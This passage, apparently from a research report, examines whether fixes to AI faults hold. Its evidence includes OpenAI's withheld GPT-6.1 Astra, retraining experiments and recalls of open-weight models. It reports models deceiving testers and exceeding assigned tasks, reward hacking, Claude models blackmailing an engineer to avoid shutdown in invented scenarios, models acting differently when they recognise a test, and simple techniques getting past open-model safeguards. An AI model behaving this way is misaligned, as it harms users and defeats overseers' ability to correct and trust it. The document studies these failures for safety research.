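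Three incidents are too few to show how often corrections fail. Even if they were a random sample, two clear failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because each attracted enough attention for outsiders to document it. The sample omits faults that companies quietly corrected before anyone noticed, which makes corrections look less effective than they are, and harms that nobody traced to a model, which makes them look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The cases do show that a developer can control every copy, know about a harm and announce a fix, and still leave much of the harm in place. To learn how often a particular kind of fix holds, researchers need to test it under controlled conditions.

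### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI instead withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

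OpenAI gave up a good deal commercially, since it had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In April 2025 it had released an update despite its testers' unease, and soon afterwards it promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release. Its decision about Astra fits that promise. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had probably also made the company more cautious.

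Stopping the model before release meant that the public did not have to notice the harm, and no fix had to reach anyone. The delay seems to have been modest, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the decision depended on tests for deception and unauthorised actions. In April 2025 OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and a similar gap in 2026 could have let a different fault through.

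Outsiders also cannot check how much harm the decision prevented. GPT-6.1 Astra might have done serious damage, or users might have noticed its faults within days and OpenAI withdrawn it as quickly as it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. The benefits of prevention are much harder to measure than those of a fast rollback because the prevented harm never occurs.

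## Controlled experiments: whether a corrected model stays corrected

In an experiment, researchers can measure a fault, apply one fix, and then look for the fault in as many situations as they like, which nobody could do with Grok or Waymo's cars. Most of these experiments test retraining, which is the slowest kind of fix and the most likely to last.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

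After retraining a model to correct a fault, a developer can check the correction only by asking the model more questions. If an ordinary program adds sales tax twice, a programmer can delete the line responsible and see that it is gone. The developer has no such line to check because all the model's answers depend on the same weights.

Even training on an unrelated subject can do damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning a model on maths problems can break its safeguards, and offers an explanation that a simplified calculation can illustrate. Each step of training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against the slope $g$ of the model's error on the new task. Let $v$ be a direction in which moving the weights would harm safety, and suppose that $g$ at first has no component along $v$, so the first step is harmless. But the slope is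 different at the new position. Its component along $v$ is now about

$$-\eta\, v^{\top} H g$$

where $H$ describes how the slope changes from place to place. Nothing keeps this quantity at zero, so later steps can drift in the harmful direction although the first one did not.

The size of the damage is hard to predict. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on harmless tasks often changed how models behaved on safety questions. For many kinds of behaviour, models fine-tuned from the same original model differed from one another by more than the average change from fine-tuning.

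Updates can also damage a model's ordinary abilities. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined questions that a model's old version got right and its new version got wrong. The researchers tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. In three updates, the better of two warning signals for picking those requests caught between 29% and 40% of the newly wrong answers. Only one update showed a clear overall gain, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one could answer.

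### Four outcomes of a fix

Suppose a chatbot recommends dangerously high doses of children's medicines. The developer retrains it on 5,000 corrected answers, and the next test finds no bad doses. That result is compatible with four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the chatbot now does | How testers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Gives correct doses wherever the subject comes up | They keep looking and find nothing |
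| Suppression | Gives correct doses in chat, but wrong ones when filling in a hospital form | Test situations unlike the training examples |
| Side effect | Gives correct doses, but refuses reasonable questions from nurses | Test other behaviour |
| Return | Gives correct doses until the next version, which gets them wrong again | Repeat the old tests on every new version |

No test can prove removal, but testers can become more confident of it as they fail to find the other three outcomes. A single fix can produce several of these outcomes at once.

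### Fixes that worked

Some of the best evidence that retraining can work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In its experiment, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task).

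Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, devise a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive scores on three to five public tests of the failure. It never saw the test questions, and it could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score combined the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed on each test. For three tests with shares $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, it was

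$$(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}$$

A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the model treated with the top method did better than the untreated model on a further test that the agents did not know existed. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the failure in simulated conversations. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

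These methods reduced the failures but did not necessarily come close to eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed about 17% to 29% of the gap, depending on what help they had.

When the agents had only one test to improve on, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This matters for fix-after-incident safety because an early incident report shows the failure in a single setting, which makes it more like one test than five. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but that is still future work.

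The researchers also ran a trial on a model closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions on it. After about 60 hours, the best solution scored 65% on an audit using simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model, and it needed only about 2,400 training examples. Claude Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on hidden tests.

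Building a filter can be quicker than retraining a model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built defences after seeing just one successful example of each of several kinds of misuse. The best filter cut the success rate of those same kinds to about 0.4% of its original level, and that of new variants to about 6.4%. It blocked few additional harmless requests.

The researchers prepared those variants in advance, whereas real users keep inventing new ones, so a defence tuned to known misuse weakens over time. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful misuse soon after it happened, so their result supports quick correction only where detection already works.

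### Faults that survive outside the tests

In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that had learned reward hacking during training also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, so a developer that ran only those tests would have concluded that the training had fully worked. But up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

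Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, which makes the model give malicious answers even to questions unrelated to code. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Malicious answers to standard questions fell almost to zero, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the researchers asked the same questions in a format resembling the faulty code.

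That is still a low rate, and the repair seems to have removed most of the fault even in the code-like format. Mixing good conversations with the bad code from the beginning worked much less well. With the code making up only 20% of the training data, the model looked fine on standard questions but gave malicious answers 22% of the time in the code-like format. The researchers knew to test that format because they had chosen the bad data themselves. A developer responding to an incident may not know which part of its training data caused the fault.

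Anthropic has also adopted the fix of telling the model during its original training that the cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with malice in general. In the 2025 study, this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that after such fixes the misbehaviour could still reappear under instructions resembling those used in training, sometimes even instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was usually weaker when their training was more like Anthropic's, but it did not disappear.

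#### Repairing the blackmail fault

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic corrected a fault in its own models. In invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did other companies' models. When Anthropic first reported the fault, in *Agentic misalignment*, it knew of no cases outside tests, and the scenarios were designed to leave the models no acceptable way to reach their goals. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without software tools.

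They compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The amounts of training are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices, averaged over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
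| More of those explained scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests, even though the advice looked nothing like them. It also gave better results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like the tests, and it hardly ever chose blackmail. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

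Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it can improve the test result without much improving the model. The developer then loses a way to detect the problem, as the software executive in Wentworth's example did when the programmers stopped writing error messages. A company under pressure after an incident will be tempted to train this way, because the incident supplies the test-like cases.

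Narrow training can still partly carry over to other tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained an agent to respect limits on its permissions in one kind of task and then tested it on another. The agent broke the rules for gain in 27% of 62 attempts, compared with 45% for an agent trained only to do the task.

#### When the model recognises a test

Test results are harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The two organizations trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consult written principles against covert action before doing anything. Covert action means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 sets of tests unlike the training, the rate of covert action fell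 from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. OpenAI cautions that the two kinds of test use different methods and says it does not fully understand why this improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the training also made the models more likely to recognise a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove any mention of being tested. The training may therefore have made the models more honest, better at noticing tests, or both.

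In the formula from the theory section, the first result for o3 would correspond to an effectiveness of about 97%, and the ChatGPT-like result to about 55%. If a hosted model caused 100 harms a day before the fix, about 1,100 harms would still occur over the following year at 97% effectiveness, and about 16,500 at 55%.

### Side effects

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied *consistency training*, which rewards a model for giving similar answers when somebody rewords a question or adds a misleading hint. Developers like it because nobody has to write the correct answers. Africa and Mani deliberately gave each of 108 models one of four faults, then tried seven versions of the method across 602 runs.

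In models with a reward-hacking fault, one version lowered the rate of cheating in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. In models with a sycophancy fault, it raised sycophancy by 19 points on average and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the results differed because the cheating took many different forms, which training for consistency tends to disrupt, while nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of agreement and praise.

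Each model had only one of these faults, so the result does not show cheating falling and flattery rising in the same model. But a developer whose model had a little of both could easily reduce one and increase the other. Consistency training also had a more direct side effect. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score (higher is worse) rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

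The average increase in sycophancy almost disappeared in models that had already been trained on human feedback, as most commercial chatbots have been. Africa and Mani still recommend testing for safety both before and after any such training.

Excessive caution is another possible side effect. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models on simulated tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Across all training methods, the safer models were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness at the same time did not remove the trade-off, even though the examples included responses that were both safe and helpful, such as gathering information and then offering the user a choice.

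### Whether fixes survive later training

Developers keep training their models after a fix, so a correction has to survive training aimed at something else. Plaut measured this by training models first on safety and then on helpfulness. If $S$ is a model's safety score, the share of the improvement that persists is

$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

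Plaut's models kept an average of 84% of the improvement from safety training after later training for helpfulness. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, a model that had both and kept 84% of the improvement would score 1.84. Earlier studies of chat had mostly found that later training erodes safety, and Plaut had expected the same. The result may depend on the task, since being careful with someone's files overlaps with being useful to them.

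*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) proposes a reason earlier safety training can protect a model. In the training it studied, a model tries actions and training reinforces those that score well. If safety training has made a harmful action very unlikely, the model seldom tries it, so later training has nothing to reinforce. But the protection depended on the design of the training tasks, and in some tasks safety training made matters worse.

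The way a developer installs a behaviour may also affect how long it lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a model during later, harmless training. The version that had trained on a written description of good behaviour before seeing examples of it lost much less of what it had learned, though this result comes from a single run. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later training. That was a fairly easy test, because the later training was also meant to make the model less harmful.

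#### The goblins

OpenAI has described a fault that got into a new version while the company was still looking for the cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often in its metaphors, and its use of the word rose by 175%. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time. They rose again with GPT-5.4, and the company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. When training this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. It applied those scores only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to the others.

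In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the faulty scoring and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's. For its coding product, Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that suppressed the goblins but left the habit in the model's weights. It also published a way to switch the instruction off for users who wanted them.

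A fix for a model can therefore miss unreleased versions. The goblins were harmless, and anyone can count how often a word appears. A similar scoring mistake that made the model slightly more flattering might have taken OpenAI much longer to find.

Faults do not seem to grow automatically from one version to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through lines of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. The goblins probably kept multiplying because training kept rewarding them.

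Progress between versions can also reverse temporarily. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked whether code written by successive models was secure as well as functional. For three Chinese developers, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between functionality and security widened in the middle version before narrowing in the newest, at least when the researchers gave each model many attempts. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have missed the temporary widening.

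### From the laboratory to deployed models

These experiments are good evidence that a fix can pass its tests and still leave the fault in place, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens in products. Most use small models, and in many the researchers planted the fault with brief training. A fault that builds up over months of ordinary training could be harder to remove. But a company can combine retraining with filters and monitoring, which few of these experiments did.

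Finding no bad answers in a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If testers collect 800 independent answers and none are bad, the true rate of bad answers could still be almost 0.4% (the usual 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of answers). Collecting more answers doesn't help if the questions leave out the situations where the model still fails. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that as AI agents take over more of this research, their work could contain systematic errors that both people and other agents miss. Such errors could lead a developer to trust a fix that had failed.

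An experiment that began with real incidents would do the most to strengthen the case for fixing after incidents. Researchers could take, say, 30 faults that companies discovered after release, and give a repair team only the first few reports of each. Independent testers would look for the faults in settings the team had not seen, including agent tasks and conversations that a model could not distinguish from real use. They would also check for side effects, and repeat all the tests on the next two versions of the model. If most of the faults stayed rare throughout, that would be strong evidence that a few reports are enough to produce a lasting repair.

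None of the experiments so far does all of this. Chen and colleagues come closest on the repair itself, but they started from several established tests of each failure rather than from a few complaints. Their agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, excluding the computing for training, so expense is probably not the main obstacle. Researchers would need detailed records of real incidents, which companies rarely publish.

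## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be called back

Many of the experiments on corrected models used open-weight models, because outside researchers need the weights to retrain a model. Each repair changed only the researchers' own copies, and the copies other people had downloaded still had the fault. Similarly, when a developer publishes a corrected version of an open-weight model, the copies people have already downloaded do not change.

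### From one upload to many copies

Developers usually publish weights on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The weights are ordinary files, so anyone who downloads them can keep them indefinitely and run the model without an internet connection. The developer then cannot search users' conversations, know how many people use the model, or block anyone who misuses it.

Some people upload their own copies of models, known as mirrors. One user who mirrored a set of image-enlarging models on Hugging Face explained that other sites had moved or removed files that working projects needed. So people make mirrors partly to guard against removal, which a recall would require.

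Some users publish compressed copies of an open-weight model, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. A model with 141 billion weights takes up about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 70 at 4 bits. Others fine-tune the model for their own purposes and publish the result under a new name. These versions can be modified and republished in turn, and a company may build one into a product without telling customers which model it came from.

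AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer gives up by publishing weights. It can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model. In terms of the five steps of a correction, the position is roughly this:

| Step | Once the weights are public |
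|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | The maker has no logs, but anyone can test the model |
| Tracing it to the model | Harder when the model runs inside other products or under another name |
| Making a fix | Possible for the maker and for anyone else with the skill |
| Reaching every copy | Nobody can ensure it, because each user decides whether to switch |
| Holding | Any user can undo the fix in their own copy |

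How much this matters depends on whether users want the fault fixed. Suppose the maker of the earlier hypothetical model, which causes 100 harms a day, publishes a perfect corrected version after four days. If a tenth of the remaining users switch each month, the average user takes about ten months to switch, and roughly 30,000 harms occur after the fix is available. With a hosted model there would be none. The daily number of harms does at least fall, because someone who gets bad medical advice from a model would prefer good advice. But people who use a model to make abusive images have no reason to install a version that refuses.

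### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. WizardLM's *Introducing WizardLM-2* offered the weights of two of them immediately under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them. Microsoft took the models down a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the team had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning output such as insults and threats. teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reported that the developers apologised and promised to release the models again after running the test.

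Several people had already downloaded the weights. The file history of alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a copy of the largest published model, dates the upload to 16 April, one day after the release. The copy was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, when its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. A 4-bit version, mlx-community's *WizardLM 2 8x22B 4bit*, lists another user's copy as its source, not Microsoft's original. By then, the model could spread without Microsoft's own files. In June 2026 the team's Hugging Face account listed no public models, though the team could have released them again elsewhere.

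OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers before Microsoft withdrew it. Within days, OctoAI worked with a testing firm, Vijil, to test the model for toxicity and reported a score of 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better. The Mixtral model that Microsoft had started from scored 89.46. OctoAI also gave a score of 92.93 for a popular chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but the separate results it published for that model average 98.49, so WizardLM-2 probably did about as well as the chat model. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good score. The test also didn't measure other dangers. Still, Microsoft may well have withdrawn a model that was no more toxic than its competitors.

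The case therefore provides little evidence about harm but a good deal about recall. It is hard to imagine much better conditions for a recall, since the weights had been public for only hours, Microsoft acted without waiting for a regulator, and nearly everyone was getting the files from one or two websites. The main obstacle was the licence, which allowed everyone who had the files to pass them on.

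### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 using computing power paid for by another company, Stability AI. The model appeared on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI soon asked the site to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, but then withdrew the request, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*. The dispute had nothing to do with safety, but it was the last chance to remove the model before it became popular.

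In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* names Stable Diffusion among the models trained on this collection. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly versions without safeguards that people often used to make abusive images.

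Runway took the model off its main page on 29 August 2024, more than eight months later, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). The page had been up for almost two years. In the month before, people and programs had downloaded the model from it more than six million times, which made it the site's most popular image generator, as IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported. (Automated systems often download a model repeatedly, so there were certainly fewer than six million users.)

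It is unclear whether this was a recall. The two safety researchers who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article had been asking companies why they still offered the model, and thought their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models. An owner who wanted copies deleted would normally say so, and Runway's statement gave the people hosting them no reason to delete them.

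Copies stayed up on both main sites. Civitai, a site popular for AI-generated pornography, kept the model and hundreds of models derived from it, and said it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers the original file as an archive. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, one user asked for help after finding Runway's page missing, and another pointed to a copy with the same content on the same site. Another copy, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was available in August 2026 and was labeled as a copy of the withdrawn original.

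A hosting site that wanted to remove copies of a model could automatically find identical files by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. The site would therefore find the original file in Comfy-Org's archive but miss the compressed version beside it, which produces much the same pictures. To find compressed and fine-tuned copies, the site would have to examine the weights or test what each model does.

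LAION, the organisation behind the image collection, worked with Stanford and child-protection organisations to publish a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", because cleaning the data affects only models trained afterwards.

### Superseded versions and descendants

Open-weight models remain in use for years after release. In September 2026, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* showed 24,702 downloads in the previous month for a model from April 2024, although far better models were free. WizardLM-2 has the same ancestor and is the same age, and a single copy of it, uploaded by alpindale, drew about 40% as many downloads. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different months and omit other copies. Even so, WizardLM-2's deletion by its maker seems to have reduced its later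 use much less than one might expect.

Download counts are a poor substitute for a completion rate. They include repeated downloads by the same user and leave out copies that someone downloaded once and has run ever since. Hugging Face does not count downloads of Comfy-Org's archive. Nobody knows what share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's users moved to a later model, whereas NHTSA can report how many cars dealers repaired.

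Nobody seems to have measured how often a fault passes from a model to its descendants either, but it must depend on how people make the descendant. Converting a model to another file format preserves everything, including its faults. One Hugging Face user who converted a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 checked that the new weights matched the source numerically. Fine-tuning is less predictable. It could weaken the fault, leave it unchanged, or damage safeguards that worked in the original, as training on maths problems did in the experiments described earlier.

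Fixes to an open-weight model do not automatically reach the versions fine-tuned from it. If the maker corrects the original, each person who fine-tuned it has to repeat their training on the corrected version and persuade their own users to switch. Many will have moved on to other projects. A correction may therefore be delayed by patch lag several times, once for each generation of fine-tuned models.

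### What can still reduce the harm

Removing a model from the main hosting sites does not stop a determined user, but many people look no further than the top search result. Hosting sites remove models inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how Hugging Face took down several models that generated songs in the Chinese president's voice. In one case, a co-founder said that making a model for political purposes broke the terms of the underlying software. Models that did essentially the same for President Biden stayed up.

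Developers can combine a safety fix with greater ability, so that users who don't care about the fix still have a reason to install the new model. This works well when people want the improvement, but it did not work for Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered the training data for its later models, but version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in summer 2024. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images, and the weak filtering presumably attracted some of its users.

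The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 forbids harmful uses, and anyone who publishes a model derived from it must pass the restrictions on. It also calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which is as close as open-weight licences usually get to a recall clause. These terms give hosting sites grounds for removing a model and give companies a reason to update. They have little force against an anonymous person with a copy at home, or against someone making child abuse images, who is already breaking criminal law.

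Controls at the point of use can do more. Many people pay a company like OctoAI to run an open-weight model on its servers instead of running it themselves. The company can keep logs, add filters, ban users and replace a faulty version, just as the provider of a closed model can. This control is strongest for the largest models, which need expensive computers, and it weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models of any given time within a year.

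Some controls do not depend on the model. The IEEE Spectrum article recommends removing "nudifying" apps from app stores, hiding them from search results and stopping payments to their makers. These measures work no matter which of hundreds of descendants an app uses. But they leave the model itself unchanged, and someone has to devise new ones for each kind of harm.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

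If a developer cannot correct its model after release, the protections it builds in beforehand have to last. Most language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Its testers hardly needed to do so when they gave recent open-weight models hacking tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but they got around that by asking again a few times.

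*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and its tests point in the same direction.

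Safeguards may survive later training better when nobody is trying to remove them. In Plaut's experiments, models kept 84% of the improvement from safety training after further training for helpfulness. This is mildly encouraging about models that people adapt for ordinary purposes, but it offers no reassurance about models that someone trains specifically to comply with harmful requests.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start by filtering the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. The paper concluded, in the words of its title, that such filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. A little extra training can uncover knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but if the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to find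 suitable documents and train the model on them.

Filtering does not stop an attacker who has the documents from training the model on them or pasting them into a request. It also requires that the subject be separable from what the model should know. That may be possible for methods of growing a particular pathogen, but the skills needed to break into a computer are largely the skills needed to write and debug software. Most importantly for fix-after-incident safety, the developer has to identify the danger before training begins. It can use what it learns from an incident to decide what to leave out of the next model's training data, but that will not improve the model already released.

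### What openness adds to a correction

Publishing weights removes options at the fourth and fifth steps, but it can help with the first three. Stanford's researchers could search LAION-5B for abuse images only because the dataset was public, and outsiders cannot search the private data behind most commercial image generators. OctoAI could test WizardLM-2 within days. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could try thousands of repairs because they were free to change the models.

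The formula from the theory section gives some idea of the value of faster detection. In the example above, an open-weight model whose users switched slowly caused about 30,400 harms in all, even though its maker needed only four days to notice the fault and publish a fix. A hosted model with a perfect, instant fix caused 30,100 when the provider took 300 days to notice. If openness did shorten detection that much, it would almost make up for the slow spread of the fix, provided that users wanted the fix. Whether it does is an open question, because a provider with logs often notices faults that no outsider would, and many open-weight models never get careful testing from anybody.

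Users can also repair their own copies without waiting for the maker, or decline a change that would make things worse for them. AISI considers it a benefit that providers cannot alter or retire an open-weight model that someone depends on. A hospital that has spent months testing one version can keep it. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, users attached to the model could also have kept it forever, including those its flattery was harming.

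Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom closed models serve badly. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the phone can't receive a better model until it has a signal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to protect itself, though a critic in the same article thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders.

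Supporters of openness often argue that people should judge a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. If three open-weight models can already write a convincing scam letter, a fourth adds almost no risk, and refusing to publish it would sacrifice real benefits. This argument is good for most releases but much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability. That release also lowers the added risk of every one that follows. Each release in a series can pass the test while the total risk rises a long way. The decision to publish first therefore needs the most care, and it comes when there is the least experience to guide it.

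### Whether the gap gives enough warning

Closed models usually reach a given ability some months before open ones. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, during which defenders can act before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. In principle, the gap preserves part of the case for learning from incidents. Society could see what goes wrong with a closed model, which its provider can still correct, and prepare for the release of an equally capable open model, which cannot be recalled.

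*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. But Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, so there were only 64 days of warning between the release of Fable 5.1 and the release of open weights that matched it. The gap then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out.

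The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

| Ability | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 64 days | Raschka |
| General, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
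| Cybersecurity, models from spring and summer 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) later found that an open-weight model published in November matched a closed one from June, so the gap has roughly held since the summer. The size of the gap also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that another index placed the model, when it first appeared, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only one closed model. AI companies may also have had equally capable private models for longer than these comparisons show, which would give more warning if they disclosed them.

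Some problems can be found and fixed within 64 days. OpenAI noticed and removed the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days. Waymo would only just have met the 64-day limit, since it took eight weeks from the first known school bus event to finish installing its fix, which then proved incomplete. The drugs that regulators eventually withdrew stayed on sale for a median of six years after the first reported reaction. A harm that builds up over a year or more of use would not yet be visible in the closed model when its open-weight equivalent came out.

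Incident records from closed models may also understate how dangerous an ability is, because providers filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, which keeps serious incidents rare. To learn what an unprotected version would do, researchers have to test the closed model with its safeguards switched off, and that is a form of prevention rather than a response to incidents.

#### The warning about hacking

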